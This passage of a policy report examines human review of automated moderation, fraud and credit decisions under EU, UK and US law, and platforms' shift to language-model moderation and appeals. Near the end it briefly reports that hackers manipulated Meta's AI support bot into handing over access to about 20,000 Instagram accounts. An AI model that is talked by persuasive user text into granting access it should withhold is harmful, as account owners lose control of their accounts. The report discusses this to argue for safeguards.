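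Griffin and Stallman extend the objection to appeals, arguing on Verfassungsblog in February 2024 that requiring a human to look over every complaint to a platform would be counterproductive. Their argument holds in the model for some complaints. If only 2% of a certain type deserve to succeed, a reviewer must be right more than 98% of the time to improve on rejecting them all. But a platform can only learn that the share is 2% by having people check some of these complaints carefully, and it needs to keep checking in case the share changes.

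Review may also serve purposes other than accuracy. Züger and colleagues describe nine roles that the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and co-authors have identified for people in automated systems, including protecting a person's dignity, slowing a process down and giving someone responsibility for the result. These are good reasons to let people talk to a human being, but not to claim that doing so makes decisions more accurate. Institutional oversight, such as a public hearing on an algorithm, may prevent many future wrongful suspensions, but it would not replace every individual review, because a family whose payments have already stopped needs someone who can restore them quickly.

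### What effective review requires

Mahlow proposes using the 14 factors to evaluate existing and planned arrangements for human involvement, a more demanding test than checking whether a person is present. The experiments and cases here most clearly support five conditions: authority, time, information, independence and feedback. Researchers have tested some of these much better than others, and mostly outside moderation and fraud work.

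An override button does not by itself give reviewers the authority to disagree with a system. The professionals in the Commission's study saw themselves as representing their employer, and in interviews they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer advice on when to depart from the AI's recommendation. A sensible rule would be to override it when the reviewer has a relevant fact that the system lacked, such as the severance payment, and otherwise to be cautious. This would keep the kind of override people are good at making and limit those based on a hunch about an applicant's industry.

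Reviewers need a way to learn facts that the machine didn't have. One German banking expert complained that online loan forms have no field for free text, so applicants with unusual circumstances cannot explain them. Bank staff sometimes get around this by processing the application by hand, as they did for a couple on parental leave. An appeal form that offers only a list of reasons has the same defect. The reviewer sees only the evidence the machine had and will probably reach the same conclusion.

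Reviewers also need enough time, because a reviewer with 20 seconds cannot use even a good explanation from a user. Green said in an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. A company can give reviewers enough time by measuring how accurately they decide difficult cases instead of measuring volume alone.

A company can make reviewers more independent by having them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes longer than clicking "agree", so it makes most sense for appeals and for the samples used to measure accuracy. The veterans' programme also offers a reason to keep the people who look for errors separate from anyone who benefits from a low error count.

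Reviewers often get no feedback. Participants in the Commission's study said they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A platform could do this by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. If reviewers accept 60 of 200 planted errors, they are missing about 30%, give or take six percentage points. The platform would have to plant correct decisions too, or it would reward reviewers who reject everything. Planted errors would also make errors more common in the queue, which might keep reviewers more alert, but every planted case takes time away from a real one.

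## What the law counts as human review

The law deals mainly with reviewers' authority, one of the five conditions for effective review. It deals much less with the time they have, which costs companies more to provide. The table compares the main rules that apply to removed posts, closed accounts and disputed payments.

| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
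|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | A fully automated decision with serious effects | Intervene on request and hear the person's side | One month, extendable by two | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A complaint about a moderation decision | Supervise the decision on the complaint | "Timely", with no number of days | 6% of worldwide turnover |
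| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | A dispute before an outside body | Nothing specific | 90 days, or 180 for highly complex disputes | 6%, for a platform that breaks its duties |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Monitor the system and be able to override it | Continuous, from December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK data law of 2025 | A fully automated decision with serious effects | Intervene on request and hear the person's side | Generally one month | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
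| US rules on electronic payments | A customer's report of an error | Nothing specific, but the bank must investigate | Ten business days, or 45 days with a temporary credit | Damages, tripled in some cases |

### The EU's ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Refusing a loan qualifies, and closing the account of someone who earns a living on a platform probably does too. The effect of removing one holiday photo is probably too small to qualify.

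AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Another exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, such as those used for fraud monitoring, an example given in the GDPR's preamble. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human review to be one of them. A customer whose payment is blocked under such a law may therefore have a weaker claim to a human reviewer than someone refused a loan.

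Article 22 also stops applying once a person has been properly involved in the decision. If a bank employee considers a case before freezing an account, the customer has no right under Article 22 to a further review, even if the employee was wrong. This gives companies a reason to have an employee review decisions before they take effect, and it costs least if that employee approves everything.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have let companies use the contract exception even when a person was available to make the decision.

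The change has not been adopted. It was missing from the member states' first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A day later, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The original Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

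### Telling a real review from a token one

Guidelines that EU data protection authorities issued in 2018 require human review to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not meet this standard.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on who makes a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score and delete incorrect data. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the details secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

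The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, the borrower would have faced a bank that couldn't explain the score and an agency that claimed it had made no decision. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a fraud score that a bank buys from a software company and follows almost automatically.

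The Court did not define "strongly" as a percentage, and the rate at which reviewers agree with a score would be a poor test. If software is right 97% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 97% of cases, only three percentage points less often than a reviewer who accepts every score without looking. In about one in five samples of 50 cases, the perfect reviewer would also agree with every score. An investigator could learn more from how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors they catch.

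Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber argued that a specialist team had manually reviewed each case before the deactivation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. A lower court accepted this defence in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked for evidence that anyone had listened to the drivers.

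The appeal court did not accept Uber's claim of human review for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling of 4 April 2023, explains that the fourth driver had been interviewed in person before losing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Uber had not shown that it gave the other three a chance to put their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court considered the reviews only symbolic. The court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions. In related rulings about Uber and its competitor Ola, the court treated the calculation of fraud scores as automated decision-making too.

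Uber still did not comply fully. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties for withholding information, not for the deactivations, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). At that rate, €584,000 equals 146 days of delay.

An interview is good evidence that a person took part, though the interviewer may have no power to change anything. Under the earlier cost assumptions, a 15-minute interview costs $7.69, five times as much as a three-minute review. That cost may be reasonable before someone loses their income, but it is hardly reasonable for every deleted comment.

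### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA lets users appeal a platform's decision whether software or a person made it, so a company can't avoid appeals by having an employee make the first decision. Users can appeal removed or demoted posts, suspended accounts and lost earnings, as well as a platform's refusal to act on a report. Most small companies are exempt. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" and send the user a reasoned decision.

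Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. This could mean that a person has to decide each appeal, or that software can propose the outcomes while staff supervise the process. The DSA's preamble supports the first reading, since it calls for human review where platforms use automated means. But it is unclear whether an employee who approves a hundred proposed outcomes with one click meets the requirement. The Amsterdam court would probably have called that symbolic, although it was applying a different law.

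Article 21 requires out-of-court dispute bodies to be independent and have the necessary expertise, but it does not expressly forbid them to decide by software. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith, though the default rulings described earlier show that this duty is hard to enforce.

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could not submit explanations or evidence with their appeals (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Without that material, a reviewer had little more information than the software did.

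That part of the case closed without a fine. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will get a text box and can attach up to three files. If Meta breaks these promises, the Commission can fine it without first proving the original breach.

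The Commission confirmed to the German news site netzpolitik.org that closing the case does not mean Meta's system complies with the law (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). It has no other open case about Meta's appeals. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence users attach and how much of that work software will do.

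### What the auditors found

The DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 of these audits, 21 of them about platforms. Auditors gave 24% of platforms, or about five, a negative opinion on their duty to inform users of appeal decisions without undue delay, up from 15% a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from the four companies audited for the first time.

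Most of the auditors' negative opinions on appeals concerned timing. Platforms handled complaints late, or were slow to tell users about the decision and their other options. Some restricted the disputed content or account data too early, which could make it harder to re-examine a case. Auditors also found that many statements of reasons left out whether software had been involved or how to appeal.

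By contrast, 90% of the audit opinions on Article 20(6), the human supervision rule, were positive. The audits are still better evidence that answers come late than that reviewers judge well, because an auditor doesn't have to decide any appeals again to confirm that qualified staff supervise them. KPMG also found that the reports did not consistently disclose how auditors had tested each duty. For Facebook and Instagram, auditors gave no overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations.

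### Rules for high-risk AI, Britain and US payments

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the system rather than the individual case. A company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

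The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and decisions to end someone's work contract. A system like Uber's would probably qualify. Content moderation is not on the list, and the entry on credit scoring exempts software that detects financial fraud. Most of the automated removals and blocked payments in this report therefore fall outside Article 14.

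These duties haven't started yet. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

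The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make fully automated decisions, with stricter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about any significant decision made this way and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act counts a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that includes. If Britain's tax authority argued under this test that employees had suspended child benefit, a court would still have to ask whether those employees could contribute anything meaningful without the payroll check.

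In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main regulation, Regulation E, require banks to investigate disputed electronic payments but give customers no explicit right to a human reviewer. Customers generally have 60 days from the relevant statement to report an error. The limits of ten business days and 45 days described earlier then apply, although the longer limit is 90 days for some payments, including those from new accounts or abroad. If the bank finds no error, it must explain why in writing and, if the customer asks, supply the documents it relied on.

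The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a court can triple the damages if the bank neither gave temporary credit nor investigated in good faith. Software could in principle do much of a proper investigation, but the Bank of America order made clear that a filter with three indicators did not count as one. Regulation E covers only payments and sets no deadline for unfreezing an account. Cash App must now decide appeals to unfreeze accounts within ten business days only because a regulator ordered it to.

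### Time, staff and qualifications

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. The 2018 guidelines imply that a reviewer needs enough time to read all the relevant data, which could take far longer than the 21 seconds that TikTok's London moderators had for a video. A fixed minimum would be a clumsy solution. Three minutes, for example, is far too long for obvious spam, and a reviewer could meet the minimum by leaving the case open on the screen.

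The DSA also lets companies decide how many content moderators to employ, though the largest platforms must publish the number, along with the moderators' qualifications and languages. This disclosure is patchy. KPMG found that auditors gave three negative opinions on it and commented on seven other reports. In December 2026, in a separate case about scam advertisements, the Commission suggested that Meta give human reviewers adequate training and resources, but did not suggest how many reviewers it should have (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

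"Appropriately qualified" could mean legal training, fluency in the user's language or two weeks of lessons on the platform's rules. For most appeals, I would put language first, because a lawyer who can't understand a joke in the user's language will misjudge it. A regulator could avoid choosing between credentials by requiring companies to show that their reviewers catch a given share of planted errors. This test would also expose teams that have too little time to review cases properly.

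### A hearing for each person or an audit of the system

Green, Griffin and Stallman would all rely less on individual reviewers. The best argument for this is that many mistakes share a cause, so an hour spent finding that cause can correct more mistakes than an hour spent reviewing cases one by one.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, and has 200 hours of reviewers' time. At three minutes per case, reviewers could decide 4,000 appeals and, if 30% were justified, restore 1,200 posts. They could instead spend 50 hours checking 1,000 randomly chosen removals. If one faulty rule had caused 20,000 of the errors, about 20 of those errors would appear in the sample. The team could use the other 150 hours to trace the rule and reverse the removals it had caused.

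| Use of 200 hours | Posts restored if one rule caused 20,000 errors | Posts restored if every error had a different cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decide appeals | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Audit random removals | about 20,000 | 200 |

The audit works far better than appeals in the first case and far worse in the second. It also misses smaller faults. A rule that wrongly removed 1,200 posts would show up about once in a sample of 1,000, and nobody would recognise a pattern from a single case. Appeals might reveal the fault sooner if the affected users complained together and someone was looking for patterns. If those users didn't know they could appeal, only an audit would find their cases.

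Supporters of individual hearings can reply that corrections per hour is the wrong measure. A company that meets a 3% error target can still wrongly remove 30,000 posts in a million, and an audit gives none of those users a right to get their post back. Average accuracy is also no comfort to someone locked out of a bank account. A right to a hearing obliges the company to answer that person, even when it would rather spend the time on other work.

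A hearing can also bring in facts that an auditor would never see. An auditor with the same file as the software would have confirmed its mistake about the borrower with a severance payment. This argument is strongest when the decision is serious and depends on personal circumstances, as with frozen accounts and stopped benefits. It is weaker for a deleted comment, where most of the evidence is on the page.

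Audits also work less well in practice than in the example. A company that audits itself has the same conflict of interest as the quality office at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose random checks did little good. The company also chooses which faults to fix, and it may lose less money by ignoring a fault that removes too many posts than by ignoring one that annoys advertisers.

The DSA requires both appeals and audits but leaves companies to decide how to divide reviewers' hours between them. A sensible division would guarantee prompt review for anyone who has lost an account, income or access to money, and reserve some hours for random checks however long the appeals queue is. For minor removals, reviewers could group similar appeals and examine a sample from each group first. The platform could restore a whole group at once if nearly all the sampled removals were wrong, but if the results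 were mixed, Article 20 would still entitle each user to a separate decision.

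## Replacing human reviewers with language models

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, could cut the cost of each review to almost nothing, so companies would not need to ration reviews so strictly. Unlike a traditional classifier, a language model can process the written rule, the post, the rest of the thread and the user's explanation, then produce a decision with reasons, much as a human reviewer would.

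A rule and a case that together run to 7,500 words come to about 10,000 tokens, the word fragments AI providers charge for. At $2 per million tokens, the model would cost 2 cents per case, compared with $1.54 for the three-minute human review in the earlier example. Reviewing TikTok's 15.4 million EU appeals from the second half of 2025 would cost about $300,000 instead of $24 million. If the model passed one appeal in ten to a person, the total would be about $2.7 million.

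The low price also changes which appeals a profit-seeking platform will review. The platform that ignored the small seller's appeal when a review cost $1.54 would review any such appeal with more than a 1% chance of success if a review cost 2 cents. Even a model that recognised only half of the wrongful removals would help these sellers more than no review at all.

Models are also fast, and a company can add computing power during a surge without weeks of recruitment. Meta (2026) reports that its AI support assistant typically responds in under five seconds, and that its new moderation systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. Using a model also avoids paying for idle hours, like those of the reviewer for a small language in the earlier example, who had too little work and cost $8 per case.

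However, a model that covers a language may still judge content in it poorly. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cites a 2025 report on training data in languages such as Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. The data contained bias and inaccuracies, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke the languages.

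A model's consistency helps when the rule is clear. If a company rewrites a rule, every copy of the model can apply the new text the same day, while some moderators will still be using last week's version. But if the model misapplies the rule, every copy makes the same mistake, whereas in a team of moderators, someone who interpreted the rule differently might get some of the cases right.

There is little independent evidence on accuracy. In the test by Levi and colleagues described earlier, professional reviewers judged videos more accurately than any of the language models, but cost nearly 40 times as much as the cheapest model. The test dates from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models. Most of the recent claims about accuracy come from companies that are already replacing reviewers with models.

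### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderation "over the next few years", each one only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods. The company would rely less on outside vendors, which include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Meta gave no similar assurance about appeals over individual posts.

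Meta also reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In one case, a system prevented an account takeover by combining three signs that look harmless separately: a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile. A moderator with 20 seconds to decide could easily miss that combination.

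The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars and said Meta was mainly trying to help fund its AI investments. Meta denied this and cited better quality. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first 50% to 2025, before the announcement.

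*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Meta's plan as replacing staff, but automating 90% of reviews does not necessarily remove 90% of the work. For example, if 900 of 1,000 cases are easy and take 20 seconds each, and the other 100 are hard and take three minutes each, reviewers spend five hours on each group. Software that decided all the easy cases would automate 90% of the reviews but save half the hours.

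The job losses have still been large. Covalen, a Dublin firm that works for Meta, put about 700 jobs at risk in April 2026, on top of 300 redundancies announced in late 2025, according to Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026). The Journal counted 720 roles at risk. More than 500 were in AI annotation (labelling data to train models), and the rest included moderators, managers and quality analysts. In Kenya, more than 1,000 annotators lost their work when Meta ended a contract in February, RMIT reports.

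In November several unnamed employees described the change to the Guardian. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The same employee had several times gone to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the team no longer existed, according to *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The employees said the systems struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. Users also found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

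Counts of wrongly restricted accounts can't yet confirm this. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Some of the increase may be because more people know about the group, and nobody has established how many of the takedowns involved AI or were mistakes. Meta told the Guardian that most of the Brazilian cases followed valid court orders or electoral rules.

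### What Meta's 13% means

Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's reply to the employees. The company said that in testing, its new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

The statement includes no baseline. Suppose human reviewers find 1,000 real violations and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. The models would find 1,100 violations and wrongly remove 87 posts, raising precision from about 91% to 93%. If the reviewers had wrongly removed only 20 posts, precision would rise from 98% to 98.4%. Both improvements are far smaller than the 60% reduction in mistakes that Meta reported for sexual solicitation. Meta's earlier claims were also about its best results. In 2025, it wrote that language models had surpassed human performance "for select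 policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

The result depends just as much on which reviewers the model is compared with. An outsourced moderator with 20 seconds per post is easier to beat than a specialist with ten minutes. In its statement, Meta doesn't say which of them it tested, how it chose the cases or who determined the right answers. If the cases were a random sample of posts, most would be easy, and we could learn little from the result about the hard cases that used to go to people.

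An average can also hide large differences between languages. In this hypothetical example, people and models judge the same posts:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 80 | 60 | −25% |
| Other languages | 20 | 27 | +35% |
| Total | 100 | 87 | −13% |

Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes overall even if users of the smaller languages experienced a third more. Documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's earlier algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, according to EFF. Those algorithms were much older than today's models, so the 77% doesn't indicate current accuracy, but it is a good reason to ask for results by language.

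Even if the models make fewer mistakes per decision, they may make more in total. If they examine twice as many posts as people did, the 87 mistakes become 174. Meta's test result is therefore compatible with one employee's warning that automated mistakes can happen at a greater scale.

Outsiders may also find it harder to check future results. Meta has begun using AI to help estimate prevalence, which could allow much larger samples and so help with rare violations. But if the model that measures prevalence misses the same violations as the model that moderates, those violations will appear in neither the statistics nor the review queue.

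### TikTok's cuts and the workers' challenge

TikTok's cuts show why job losses are a poor measure of what AI can do. On 22 August 2025 the company told its London moderators that it planned to end moderation there. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), more than 400 jobs were at risk, and TikTok said it would invest in AI and concentrate the work in fewer sites worldwide. People elsewhere may therefore have taken over some of the work. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that platforms also moved some activity when they cut hundreds of jobs in Ireland and Spain.

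The London moderators were due to vote on forming a union seven days after the notice. Two of them sent TikTok a legal letter alleging unlawful treatment and unfair dismissal, and asked to keep their jobs or get them back. *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*, a press release from Foxglove, the non-profit supporting them, describes internal documents from May 2025. These show that the company still planned to use London moderators until at least the end of the year, and they mention types of content that needed human judgement. Foxglove also reports that moderators sometimes had as little as six seconds to make a decision, which left little time for that judgement.

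TikTok called the claim baseless and said the cuts were part of a global reorganisation, according to Sky News' *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts*. Cuts in other countries fit this explanation. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) lists earlier cuts in the Netherlands and Germany, and about 300 planned job losses in Dublin in July 2026, mostly in trust and safety, the department that includes moderation. But a company can have a global plan and still time one part of it to stop a union. By January 2026, former London workers had taken legal action over their dismissals, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026).

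Four former quality analysts brought another case. Foxglove alleges in *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* that TikTok advertised jobs almost identical to theirs with an added "AI Element", although the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools. By Foxglove's account, TikTok rejected every union member who applied and chose only non-members. TikTok confirmed the dismissal of the last 11 analysts on 1 December 2025.

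British MPs asked TikTok how it would keep users safe with fewer moderators. TikTok replied that evidence showed the cuts would make moderation more effective, but it did not share its data or risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025).

TikTok publishes how much it automates. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. The rest could still amount to 5.6 million videos. The percentage covers only removals, so it leaves out every video that a moderator checked and allowed.

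### When a model judges the appeal

A model can decide both first reviews and appeals, but an appeal is much less useful if it repeats the first review's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly removes 100 posts and all 100 users appeal. A reviewer who judges independently and is right 90% of the time will restore about 90. The same model, given the same posts and rule, may restore almost none, because whatever caused its first errors hasn't changed.

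Statisticians call errors correlated when two reviewers tend to make them on the same cases. Let s be the share of the first model's errors that the second reviewer is bound to repeat, perhaps because both learned from the same faulty examples. If the second reviewer corrects a share q of the other errors, then

posts restored = 100 × (1 − s) × q.

With q at 90%, and another copy of the second reviewer checking the posts that are still down, the results are:

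| Share of errors in common | Restored by one review | Restored by two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 45 | about 50 |
| 80% | 18 | about 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 2 cents per review, a company could afford to review every appeal ten times. But with 80% of the errors in common, it would restore at most 20 posts, however many reviews it ran.

The company's statistics would also look better. An independent reviewer reverses 90 wrong removals and the correlated one reverses 18, so reversals fall by 80% even though the original model is no more accurate. The minimum error count that Agarwal and colleagues derive from reversals would still be valid, but it would be so low that it would rarely reveal a problem. High agreement between the two models would be just as misleading.

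Using a different model for appeals helps only if it makes different mistakes. Meta trained its moderation models partly on past human decisions in appeals, heise online reports. The company first used Google's Gemini and has since told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If a company used one model for first decisions and another for appeals, but trained both on the same human decisions, the two might still share errors from those decisions.

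The user's explanation can help the model correct some of the shared errors. Suppose 40 of the 80 shared errors in the example happened because the model lacked a fact, such as a video's educational purpose, and the users now supply it. If the model judges 90% of those cases correctly, it restores another 36 posts, for a total of 54 instead of 18.

A company needs human reviewers to measure s. It can give them a random sample of rejected appeals without telling them what either model decided. If they would restore 15% of the posts, then about 15% of the rejections were wrong, allowing for the reviewers' own mistakes. EU law rules out deciding appeals solely by automated means, but staff supervising the process without such samples would have little chance of noticing errors that both models make.

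### Learning from human decisions

A language model needs fewer human decisions as training examples than an older classifier does, because it can apply a written rule directly. It still needs human decisions where the rule is vague, the slang is new or a local event has changed what a phrase means.

If people make a million decisions a month and a new coded insult appears in one post in 100,000, they will see it about ten times. If models take over a random 90% of those decisions, people will see it about once, which is hardly enough to recognise a pattern. In a language with 100 cases a week, the same change leaves ten new human decisions a week.

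A company can offset much of this by choosing cases well, for instance by sending people unfamiliar phrases and posts on which two models disagree. This would miss posts where both models confidently misread the insult, so the company would have to include some random cases too. RMIT notes that companies are increasingly replacing basic annotators with specialists. Fewer but more careful decisions could make better training data than millions made in 20 seconds each, as long as the specialists know the languages and communities involved.

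Training a model on its own past verdicts is no substitute for human reviewers, because the model would learn to treat every uncorrected wrong removal as correct. A model trained on old human decisions also learns the mistakes that tired moderators made under a quota. When the rules change, the company must work out which old decisions still count.

The cuts at TikTok and Covalen included quality analysts, who check other people's decisions. A company moving to AI arguably needs more of this work, at least at first, because one unnoticed error can affect thousands of users. According to heise online, the Financial Times also reported internal criticism that Meta lacks adequate measures of how well its models perform. Meta rejects that criticism.

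### Fraud alerts

Banks could use language models as agents, programs that carry out several steps by themselves. For a payment alert, an agent could gather the records an analyst would check, then draft a recommendation. There is little public evidence on moderation, and much less on how well such agents judge real alerts.

The illustrative bank described earlier needed 1,860 analysts on duty to spend ten minutes on each alert. If an agent did the searching and left analysts four minutes of reading and judgement per alert, about 740 could do the work. But they would see only what the agent had collected. If it overlooked a complaint about the recipient, the analyst would probably approve the payment, so the bank should have analysts investigate some alerts from scratch and compare the results.

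Criminals also adapt to whatever the software accepts. A post usually stays the same while a moderator judges it, but a thief who learns which explanation gets a payment released can reuse it the next day. A bank would therefore need to keep retesting an agent even after it had performed well.

### Appeals written with AI

People who file complaints can use language models too. Britain's employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, had a backlog of 64,000 cases by August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise* (2026) reports that AI tools have contributed to a surge in claims and that judges are struggling with long AI-generated submissions. Claims can also rise for other reasons, such as layoffs, so the backlog alone doesn't show how much AI added. Platforms, insurers and ombudsmen (bodies that settle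 complaints against companies) could easily face the same pressures, though there is less public evidence from them.

Most people whose posts a platform removes don't appeal, so the number of appeals could grow a lot. If AI tripled TikTok's EU appeals to 46 million per half-year, reviewing them at three minutes each would cost $71 million instead of $24 million. If the appeals were also longer and took four minutes each, the cost would be $95 million. Platforms may also encourage the increase. Meta's support assistant, for example, tells users why Meta removed a post and how to appeal.

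Some of the additional appeals could be strong. Many people with a good case never appeal because they struggle with the language or don't know which facts matter, and a chatbot can help with both. A clear paragraph about why a photograph is educational may also save a reviewer time. But AI can also write a fluent argument for a hopeless case or invent a supporting fact, so reviewers can judge less than they used to from how well an appeal is written. They would have to check the evidence more often, and the backlog would grow even if the number of appeals did not.

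A company may respond by having a model summarise the appeals. This saves reading time, but the summary may leave out an unusual detail that should decide the case. Limits on length are cheaper and do little harm if they leave enough room for the facts. Charging or penalising people for using AI would be a mistake because it would hurt those who need help with writing.

Users can also manipulate a model through the text they send it. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. An appeal to restore a locked account also asks for access, so a company should not let a model grant one just because the message is persuasive. It can require proof of identity through a separate system that the model cannot override.

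### Proposals for automated moderation

Early in the pandemic, EFF wanted automated moderation to be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. It now treats automation as permanent. In their July 2026 post, York and McSherry make eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers. They say companies should use automation to help moderators, not replace them, and disclose when and how they use it. Companies should also audit it for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and check that their vendors follow the same principles. York and McSherry say lawmakers should avoid forcing companies to automate.

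EFF also wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly, after letting users provide context. This would protect people from correlated machine errors, but at three minutes per appeal TikTok would need about 1,140 reviewers for the EU alone. TikTok could instead let a model restore posts but require a person to confirm every refusal. It reversed 7.1 million decisions in half a year. If a model had correctly granted five million of those appeals, human reviewers would have had about a third fewer appeals to decide. The model might also restore some threats and scams, so this approach suits categories where a wrongly restored post does little damage.

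Meta's Oversight Board was more welcoming of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw potential for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less harm to moderators. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They asked Meta to run regular audits based on actual performance and to publish its test results, including those from different cultures and conflict zones.

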